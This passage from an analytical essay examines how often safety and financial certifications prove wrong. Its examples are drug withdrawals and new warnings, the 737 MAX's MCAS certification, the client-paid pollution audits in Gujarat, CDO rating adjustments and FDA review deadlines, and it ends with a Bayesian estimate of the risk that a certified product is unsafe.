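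Only parts of these cases are good evidence that certification is unreliable. The CDO ratings are the strongest example, since professional certifiers studied the product against a numerical standard and their ratings were wrong by an enormous margin. Canada's approval of thalidomide was also a clear failure. But thalidomide as a whole is a poor reason to distrust regulators, because the FDA kept it off the American market by demanding evidence. The Therac-25 is mainly a reason to ask what the certifier examined. It can't show that thorough software review is unreliable, because its software had no such review before the machine went on sale.

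The CDOs weaken critics' argument that the cases were rare exceptions, because more than 80% of one year's deals failed. AAA mortgage securities had a much better record, but that record would have been a very poor guide to the performance of AAA CDOs, even though the same agencies gave both the same rating.

Critics who want to leave out the Therac-25 can fairly say that the FDA never vouched for its software. But the FDA cleared thousands of other devices in the same way, and most of those caused no known disaster. If the Therac-25's clearance was not really a judgement about safety, neither were the other clearances, so critics can't count them as safety certificates that proved right.

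## How often certificates fail when certificates are counted

Researchers have to count approvals to find out how often regulators are wrong, rather than how often flights crash. Drug approvals are the easiest to count, since regulators publish lists of them and each covers one product. Most counts find that 1% to 6% of new drugs later leave the market, usually because they are unsafe. If new safety warnings also count as failures, the share rises to about a third or more.

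### Drugs withdrawn from sale

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Three, or 1.4%, left the market for safety reasons. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.9%.

A BMJ blog lists the three drugs as valdecoxib, tegaserod and efalizumab. Natalizumab is missing, presumably because it went back on sale, so even a count of withdrawals can omit it. Efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, was permanently withdrawn after it was linked to PML, the same brain infection. Psoriasis is rarely life-threatening, whereas multiple sclerosis, which natalizumab treats, can be severely disabling, so regulators could reasonably treat the two drugs differently.

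Canada's record is somewhat worse. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted 528 new drugs approved there from 1990 to 2009. By October 2013, 22 of them (4.2%) had left the market, 19 (3.6%) for safety reasons. Of the other three, two left because their harms outweighed their benefits, though they had no specific safety problem, and one left for a vague reason concerning the conduct of its clinical trials. The gap between 3.6% and the American 1.4% could be partly due to chance.

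The Canadian withdrawal rate stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% in each five-year period. The regulator may have become no better or worse at spotting dangerous drugs. But Lexchin points out that reports of side effects rose about ninefold between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. If officials became better at noticing harm after approval and still withdrew the same share of drugs, their reviews before approval may have become less strict. We can't tell which explanation is right from the withdrawal rate alone.

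Counting approvals also gives every drug the same weight. The painkiller rofecoxib was the tenth most prescribed drug in Canada in 2003, the year before its withdrawal. It counts as one failure among 528 approvals, the same as a withdrawn drug that hardly anyone took. Lexchin wanted to know how many people had taken each drug before it was withdrawn, but no public data were available.

Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied a riskier group in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients early, on indirect evidence that it works. Of the 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020, two (3.8%) had left the market for safety reasons by April 2025. That is nearly three times the rate Downing and colleagues found, but two cases are far too few to show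 a real difference.

### Withdrawals for "commercial reasons"

The lowest figure comes from the European Union. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) identified 498 new medicines approved through the EU's central procedure from 2011 to 2023. By October 2025, companies had given up the approvals of 42, but only one for safety reasons. Ingenol mebutate, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, was approved in 2012 and withdrawn in 2020 after evidence linked it to skin cancer. Before approval, 1,165 people had used it, none for more than three days, so the trials could not have detected a cancer that takes years to develop.

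One safety withdrawal in 498 is 0.2%, whereas Lexchin cites a count of 16 withdrawals among 289 EU approvals from 1999 to 2009, or 5.5%. The difference is more likely due to how Bouwman and colleagues classified withdrawals than to regulators becoming more than 25 times better in a decade. Their study took the reasons from the withdrawal letters, and the other 41 letters all gave commercial reasons.

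A drug's safety problems can give its manufacturer a commercial reason to drop it. Doctors may stop prescribing a drug with bad side effects once a better one is available, and it then stops making money. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) examined 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA had banned 78, and manufacturers had discontinued the other 88. Most discontinuations were for business reasons or because the drug was obsolete, but safety was sometimes the main reason and sometimes one of several. In some cases the manufacturer gave no exact reason.

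So the true European rate lies between 0.2%, if every letter gave the full reason, and 8.4%, if every withdrawal was about safety. It is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, since companies drop many drugs because they don't sell. Bouwman and colleagues conclude from the single safety withdrawal that the EU's plans for managing drug risks have been adequate, but the letters aren't enough evidence for that conclusion.

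### When a new warning counts as a failure

Regulators usually respond to a newly discovered danger with a warning rather than a ban. The most serious kind in the US is the boxed warning, printed in a box on the drug's official label. The FDA also publishes safety communications about particular risks. Downing and colleagues counted 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications along with the three withdrawals. These 123 events affected 71 drugs, or 32% of those approved. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

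Nearly 99% of the 222 approved drugs were not withdrawn for safety reasons, but about a third turned out to have a danger serious enough for a new official notice.

Among the 52 cancer drugs, 69% had some safety action, compared with 32% in the earlier study, but Mooghali and colleagues used a broader definition. They included additions to the "warnings and precautions" section of the label, which is less serious than a boxed warning. Such additions affected 33 of the 52 drugs. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, four a safety communication, and two were withdrawn. By the earlier study's definition, between six and twelve of the cancer drugs (12% to 23%) had a safety event, depending on how much those groups overlap. That is lower than 32%, although many of these drugs had been on sale for a shorter time.

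The count also depends on how hard anyone looks for failures. The FDA had required follow-up studies that included safety analyses for 13 of the cancer drugs. Twelve of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for these analyses because it was already worried about those drugs, but Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may find more of the harm. If so, a regulator that monitors drugs carefully will appear to have approved more bad ones than one that doesn't.

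Some new warnings are almost certain because trials before approval are small. Bouwman and colleagues found that companies had tested a typical new EU medicine on 1,787 people if it was for a common disease, and on only 333 if it was for a rare one. A side effect that occurs in about one patient in 1,000, as PML did with natalizumab, would have a 17% chance of not appearing among 1,787 people and a 72% chance of not appearing among 333. Even if one or two cases did appear, they could easily be mistaken for bad luck.

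For most drugs with a new warning, the FDA evidently still thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. Had it known about those risks from the start, it would probably have approved the drugs with the warning on the label. By that standard, the approval was right and the later warning shows that the system works.

But patients rely on the label as well as the approval. Someone who took one of these drugs in its first four years may have had no way of learning about the danger, and might have refused the drug or asked for extra blood tests had they known. A new warning therefore seems best described as a failure to state the risks fully, which is less serious than approving a drug that should never have been sold.

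Half of Lexchin's 22 withdrawn drugs had first received a serious safety warning, typically about 11 months before withdrawal. Most warnings don't lead to a withdrawal, though. In the American count, 71 drugs had a safety event, but only three were withdrawn for safety reasons.

### The length of follow-up

A drug approved last year has had little time to fail, so a short study would miss many withdrawals. Of the 22 Canadian drugs Lexchin lists, only six were withdrawn within two years of approval and 14 within five. A synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin stayed on the market longest, for more than 21 years, before officials withdrew it over a risk of cancer.

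This matters most for the European figure, which includes drugs that had been approved for less than two years when the researchers checked. Lexchin's figure will also rise if any of the later drugs are withdrawn after 2013. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older American estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings in that study came after the first seven years.

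All these rates can therefore undercount failures. They can also overcount them, because a withdrawal doesn't prove that the original approval was wrong. If a safer alternative arrives ten years after a drug is approved, regulators may withdraw the drug even though it was worth its risks when they approved it.

### How the 737 MAX was certified

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX by amending a type certificate from 1967. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

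The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The MAX had two sensors on the sides of its fuselage that measured the angle between the wing and the air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots worked out how to stop it. The sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

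Boeing had already installed a safer version of MCAS on a tanker for the US Air Force. That version used two sensors, acted only once each time it was triggered, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control stick.

MCAS could rely on one sensor and still pass the FAA's rule against single catastrophic failures because Boeing did not classify an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) notes that Boeing classified it as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the House committee, this classification was too low to require a backup such as a second sensor.

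The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds by following the usual procedure. But a faulty sensor also set off several other alarms, some of which seemed unrelated to the stabiliser. Boeing's simulator tests did not include all these alarms, so, like the tests on the first 737's fuselage, they left out the conditions that would have exposed the designers' mistake.

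Unlike the engineers who designed that fuselage, Boeing already had evidence against its assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS operate at lower speeds. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after this change. An engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and colleagues discussed faulty sensors again in June 2016 but decided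 that no redesign was needed.

### What the FAA checked

The FAA first planned to approve the most relevant safety analysis itself, but in December 2016 it delegated that approval to its deputies at Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a second analysis because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

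FAA staff knew that MCAS existed and had seen the expanded version in flight tests. But Boeing had presented it as a small change to an existing system and had not updated some of the certification documents. A joint review by aviation authorities found that separate groups had each received fragments of the information, so it was hard for anyone to see how much the system could do. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX that needed special attention, and none was specifically about MCAS.

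After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the certification and found no violation of the rules. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the transportation department's inspector general also thought both had followed established processes, but that weaknesses in them had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that the design relied on them to step in.

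The House committee draws the opposite conclusion from the same finding, arguing that if an aircraft that complied with the rules crashed twice in five months, the rules must be seriously flawed. That seems right, but the certificate was a false assurance whether or not anyone broke a rule. It included a finding that no feature made the aircraft unsafe, but MCAS made it unsafe.

### Two crashes and a forecast

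On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not that the crew had cut the power. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

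On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. The order didn't mention MCAS, which many pilots had never heard of because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement.

By 3 December the FAA had estimated how many fatal accidents would occur if nobody fixed the software. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the number at 15.4 over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The House committee says the FAA forecast more than 2,900 deaths over 30 years, while Marco News gives the period as 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because Boeing was working on a correction that the agency expected by July 2019.

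That decision looks less reckless if we convert the forecast into a risk for the fleet at the time. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate comes to about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. At most 387 MAXs were in service over the next three months, so the forecast implied about a 1% chance of another crash in that time.

The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. Soon after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa, one of its sensors failed and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators then grounded the MAX.

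The 1% forecast was probably far too low, though an event that unlikely can still happen. The FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, which was much the same belief that had made the original certificate wrong. But a faulty sensor had set off MCAS on three known flights. Two of them crashed, and the third might have too without the extra pilot. The NTSB also found that the assumptions behind the certificate did not match what the crews faced, which included several alarms going off at once.

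### The MAX's accident rate

The 737 MAX had made about 650,000 flights when regulators grounded it. Two of those flights ended in fatal crashes, a rate of about 3.1 per million. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives a rate of roughly two per million, from industry officials who relied on unofficial data. Both rates count the same two crashes, so the officials must have assumed about a million flights.

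The size of the fleet suggests that a million flights is too high. Airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017 and had about 240 by the Lion Air crash. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash. If deliveries were fairly steady within each period, a million flights would mean each aircraft averaged nearly ten a day. With 650,000 flights, the average is about six, which is still busy for an airliner of this size.

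The MAX's fatal crash rate was about 30 times that of the previous 737 model, which had one fatal crash per 10 million flights according to Boeing data that ProgramBusiness cites, and about 11 times the world average for 2012–2016. Two crashes are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the MAX is wide, from one crash in 90,000 flights to one in 2.7 million. But even the lowest risk in that range is above the world average. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more crashes in its first 650,000 flights would have been about one in 500. The MAX's record is much stronger evidence of a bad design than Concorde's single crash.

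### How many aircraft types have failed

The more useful number for judging type certificates would be the share of jetliner types that have had a fatal accident investigators traced to the design. No standard count seems to exist, and the accidents already described show why it would be hard to agree on one.

The Comet and the 737 MAX clearly belong on the list. The DC-10 might, because 112 people died in 1989 after its tail engine exploded and disabled the hydraulics. The original 737 might also belong because of Aloha flight 243, and Concorde might because of its paired engines. But other factors, such as poor maintenance or debris on the runway, also contributed in each of those three cases.

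That makes at least two types by a strict standard and at least five by a looser one. The list is incomplete, since it includes only accidents that came up for other reasons. Even if there have been 50 types of jetliner, design flaws would have contributed to fatal accidents in at least one type in ten by the looser standard. This is a rough minimum, but it is very different from a rate of one fatal accident in several million flights.

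It is also unclear what should count as one certificate. The FAA approved the MAX, the 13th model of 737, under an amended version of the original certificate. If the whole 737 family counts as a single type, Aloha and the MAX together are one failure. Counting every model separately would lengthen the list of successes, but most of them would be close copies of one another.

Airworthiness directives, such as the emergency order of November 2018, are a much broader measure. The FAA issues them to make owners correct unsafe conditions it has found in products it already certified. Directives are routine, so if each one counted as a failed certificate, most airliner types would probably have failed. Some of the faults are serious. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, told reporters that forecasts like the one for the MAX had predicted up to ten fatal accidents for other aircraft.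 Those forecasts assume that the fault is never fixed, which directives are meant to prevent.

Directives, like new drug warnings, show that the original approval missed something, but also that the regulator kept looking. Neither count includes dangers that officials saw and decided to accept. For example, at least 18 FAA specialists and managers objected that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, and senior managers overruled them. If that decision was wrong, nothing will show it until fragments from an engine cut the cable.

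### Medical devices

For medical devices, the nearest equivalent to a withdrawal is a recall. The recalls counted by Congress's auditor in the 1980s averaged about 270 a year, including eight in the most serious class. Compared with the roughly 4,900 clearances a year in the mid-1990s, that is about one recall for every 18 clearances and one recall in the most serious class for every 600.

Those ratios can't be used as failure rates, because the figures come from different years and many recalls concern devices cleared long before. A company may also recall a single badly made batch of a device whose design is good. Lexchin left out such batches when counting drugs, but the device figures probably include many of them. But many dangerous devices may never have been recalled, because the FDA learned of so few hospital accidents.

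### The counts compared

| Regime | Unit | Strict failure | Broad failure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, US (Downing and colleagues) | Approved drug | 3 of 222 withdrawn for safety (1.4%) | 71 of 222 with any safety event (32%) | Approved 2001–2010, followed to 2017 |
| New drugs, Canada (Lexchin) | Approved drug | 19 of 528 withdrawn for safety (3.6%) | 22 of 528 withdrawn for any of the reasons counted (4.2%) | Approved 1990–2009, followed to 2013 |
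| Cancer drugs with accelerated approval, US (Mooghali and colleagues) | Approved drug | 2 of 52 withdrawn for safety (3.8%) | 36 of 52 with any safety action (69%) | Approved 2011–2020, followed to 2025 |
| New medicines, EU (Bouwman and colleagues) | Approved medicine | 1 of 498 withdrawn for safety (0.2%) | 42 of 498 withdrawn for any reason (8.4%) | Approved 2011–2023, followed to 2025 |
| Jetliners, worldwide (rough minimum) | Aircraft type | At least 2 of perhaps 50 | At least 5 of perhaps 50 | 1950s onwards |
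| Medical devices, US | Recall | 48 in the most serious class | 1,635 in all classes | Fiscal years 1983–1988 |

The definition of failure affects these results more than the choice of country does. In the drug counts, failure rates range from 0.2% to 3.8% under strict definitions and from 4.2% to 69% under broad ones. Critics who call certification failures rare exceptions are right about withdrawals, though a rate of one approval in 70, or even one in 30, is far higher than the one in millions that people associate with flying. People who say that a third of approved drugs turn out to be unsafe treat every new warning as if it were a withdrawal.

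## What makes some certificates less reliable than others

A single failure rate can mislead because it may combine certifiers who work under very different conditions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 certificates are wrong, a false assurance rate of 2%. If careful certifiers issued 900 of the certificates and were wrong 1% of the time, the other 100 certificates were wrong 11% of the time. Anyone who relied on one of those 100 and assumed the 2% average applied would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than five.

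People who trust certificates and people who distrust them could both be right about different certificates. Researchers can check this by comparing the reliability of certificates issued under different conditions. They have the best evidence on how reliability depends on who chooses and pays the certifier.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

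As safeguards, the Gujarat High Court, which set up the system, barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and let the board strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken.

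Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with a different arrangement. It covered all 473 plants that they judged eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and put them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
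- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

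Near the end of the experiment, engineers also rechecked some plants still audited under the old rules. They found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often by putting them just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The 29% is a share of all readings, including those that auditors reported as over the limit. The false reports would be a higher share of the readings that auditors passed, which is closer to a false assurance rate.

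Some of these errors may not have been the auditors' fault, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. But plants under the new rules had at least as much reason to do this, so it can't explain why their audits were more accurate.

The improvement also doesn't seem to come from using more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found more truthful reports under the new rules when they compared reports within the same firm. If a firm can be honest for one client and not for another, its general reputation may be a poor guide to the reliability of a particular certificate.

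About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The board kept its harshest penalties for readings far over the limit, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an accurate audit. The board later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in its revised rules of January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

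The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment doesn't reveal how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients if auditors hadn't been assigned at random. So the experiment can't show that being paid by the client is enough to corrupt an audit, since auditors under the old rules were also underpaid and hardly ever checked.

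Pollution readings are also much easier to check than safety designs. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later to see whether the auditor was right, but no one can check a finding that an aircraft will avoid catastrophic failures for decades that way. A design certifier who depends on a client's money may face the same temptation with less risk of being caught, but the experiment didn't measure how often such certifiers give in.

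Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that graded the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests that the problem is not limited to factories in Gujarat.

### Room for judgement

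Rating agencies used models to grade securities, which should have limited how far an analyst could favour a client. Griffin and Tang (2009) tested this in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, using data from one of the three main agencies on 916 CDOs. CDOs are securities built from other debt, and their ratings failed badly in 2008. For each CDO, Griffin and Tang compared the share that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency actually rated AAA.

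The actual AAA share of a deal was larger than the model allowed by an average of 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of deals with the lowest scores, the model allowed an average of 42.6% of the deal to be AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 points. It added almost nothing in the top fifth. AAA shares therefore varied much less between good and bad deals than they would have under the model alone.

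Griffin and Tang found that features that could justify overruling the model, such as insurance or an experienced manager, did not explain analysts' adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered more downgrades by July 2009. The deals' underlying risk is not enough to explain this, because the model had already given them a smaller AAA share to account for that risk, and the adjustments largely cancelled the reduction.

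The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA notes (92.4% in the paper's introduction) met only the default standard for AA, the next grade down. Only 1.4% of the CDOs met the AAA standard. Around April 2007 the agency began applying the standard to most new deals, so it was evidently able to. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the notes it rated AAA would on average have earned only BBB and been worth about 20% less.

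The ratings would have been inaccurate even if the agencies had followed their models, because those models set the correlation too low. Judgement can also make a certifier stricter, as when the FAA lets experience overrule a calculated probability. Judgement is more dangerous when the person using it has a reason to favour one outcome.

Rating analysts did have such a reason. The banks that put CDOs together had free access to the rating software, so they often knew the model's result before they asked for a rating. If a bank and an agency disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and perhaps use another agency. So this study can't separate the effect of discretion from the effect of who pays.

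### Approving against the clock

Drug companies also pay fees to the FDA, and by 2008 these covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs. But a company can't take its application to a more lenient American regulator. Instead, the fees came with pressure to meet deadlines. Under a 1992 law, the agency agreed to review 90% of applications on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs and within 12 months, later ten, for others. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

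Approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, calculated the chance that a priority drug still under review would be approved in each month. After the law took effect, that chance peaked in the sixth month, which it had not done before. Approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth.

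Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already claimed in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that these last-minute approvals were less safe. They reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of other drugs. FDA officials found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

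The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is still a threefold difference, but it is based on about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If five of the 13 were counted by mistake, the first rate would fall to 9%, so a dispute over a few records can change the comparison substantially.

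Carpenter and colleagues extended the study to approvals up to 2007 and found larger effects. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. They suggested that hurried reviewers spend too little time on the final stages, such as agreeing on the label and planning how to manage the drug's risks.

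In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this data set also contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study.

He and Schick both worked on a later test, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that how close a drug's approval came to its deadline did not predict either outcome. With only 11 withdrawals, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect, but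 they would probably have noticed a sevenfold one.

Both sides in this dispute had a stake in it, since Carpenter was defending his own finding and the FDA's economists were defending their employer. The deadline effect may be real but smaller than he estimated. The 2017 study found two better warning signs. Drugs that had received priority review were 3.51 times as likely as others to get a new boxed warning. Drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were 3.88 times as likely to get another, usually for an unrelated danger. Priority drugs get a faster review, but they also tend to treat serious diseases in new ways, so the faster review may not be the cause of the added warnings. Even so, a doctor can learn on the day of approval whether a drug received priority review and whether it has a boxed warning.

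*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines when regulators around the world approve drugs, without relying on official deadlines. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% across the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the US but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West. The researchers think officials hurry to finish work before a break.

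Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. The difference was similar for drugs approved in the last ten days of a month. Cohen and colleagues found that the December drugs were no more novel than others, which is evidence against regulators leaving difficult drugs until then. Companies also did not seem to be timing risky applications for a December decision.

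These results are harder to attribute to a few misclassified drugs, but reported side effects are a crude measure. A popular drug can collect more reports than an unpopular one even if it is safer, although the pattern remained after adjusting for use in the US. Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Even the lower figure assumes that a more careful review would have prevented every extra reported death, which is doubtful because a report records only a suspicion that the drug was responsible. More side effects also don't prove that the approvals were wrong, since the regulator might have approved the same drugs with a lower dose or a clearer warning.

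### When certifiers are too strict

Cohen and colleagues point out that hasty approvals could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. A regulator that refuses a good drug, or takes years to approve it, can also cause deaths. But nobody can name the patients who would have survived, so these refusals and delays rarely become famous. A list of well-known failures will therefore make certifiers look too lenient even if they are mostly too strict.

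Officials might be too strict for the same reason, since the public will blame them for approving a dangerous drug but probably not for keeping a useful one off the market. But Cohen and colleagues also describe a pressure to approve. Companies and patients protest at once when a regulator rejects a drug, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. The FDA also cites the number of drugs it has approved when it asks Congress for money. We can't tell from officials' incentives alone whether they more often approve bad drugs or reject good ones.

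In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how strict the agency should be. A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. They estimated the harm from each mistake using US data on the burden of disease, then looked for the standard of proof that would minimize the expected total harm.

The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they assume has no existing therapy, would be 27.9%. They see no case for a much looser standard for less deadly conditions such as prostate cancer.

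An invented example shows what the looser threshold would mean. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 20 work, in trials large enough to detect a working drug 80% of the time under the usual standard. If the trials stay the same size, the results are roughly these:

| | 2.5% threshold | 27.9% threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Working drugs approved, out of 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Useless drugs approved, out of 80 | 2 | 22 |
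| Share of approvals that are wrong | 11% | 53% |

The looser standard adds about four working drugs and 20 useless ones. For people who will otherwise die soon, that could be worthwhile, even though more than half of the approvals would be wrong. A low false assurance rate therefore doesn't always mean that a certifier is good, because it may be refusing too much.

The result depends heavily on the harms included in the calculation. Useless drugs can have serious side effects, and patients who take one may miss the chance to try something better. Doctors might also stop paying attention to approvals if half of them were wrong. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure of 27.9%. If the best standard varies with the disease, a regulator that applies a 2.5% standard to every disease will be too strict or too lenient for some patients.

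### How strong each link is

The evidence is mostly individual cases or very small counts for three conditions in the table: novel designs, checking by the manufacturer's own staff (as at Boeing), and accelerated drug approval.

| Condition | Strength of the link to false assurance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays the auditor, with few rechecks | Strong for pollution readings, plausible for safety designs | A randomised experiment, but one that changed several things at once |
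| Certifier can depart from its own model or standard | Moderate | 916 securities, but from one agency whose clients also paid it |
| Official review deadline is close | Weak and disputed | Carpenter and colleagues found large effects, but FDA economists could not confirm them |
| Year or month is about to end | Moderate for side effects, weak for wrong approvals | Similar results in the US and EU, but based on reported side effects |
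| Drug had priority review or a boxed warning at approval | Moderate for new warnings | Large differences among 219 drugs, perhaps because the drugs themselves are riskier |
| Design is novel | Moderate | Good reasons to expect it, but few cases and some successful new designs |
| Manufacturer's staff do the checking | Weak | The 737 MAX is one clear failure, but many sound aircraft had similar checks |
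| Drug had accelerated approval | Weak | Only two safety withdrawals among 52 cancer drugs |

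## What a past failure rate says about the next certificate

Someone deciding whether to rely on a new certificate wants to know how likely the product is to be unsafe even though it passed. A past failure rate is a good estimate of this only if the new product comes from a field much like the one where the rate was measured.

### Bayes' rule for certificates

Let *p* be the share of examined products that are safe, *s* the chance that a safe product passes, and *f* the chance that an unsafe one passes (the false-pass rate). If a certifier examines *N* products, *pN* of them are safe, and *psN* of those get a certificate. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are unsafe, and (1 − *p*)*fN* of those get one too. Dividing the unsafe certified products by all the certified products cancels the *N*:

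Chance that a certified product is unsafe = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*]

Take a certifier who passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, so *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.10:

| Share of products that are safe (*p*) | Safe and certified, per 1,000 examined | Unsafe and certified, per 1,000 examined | Chance that a certified product is unsafe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
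| 0.5 | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 190 | 80 | 30% |

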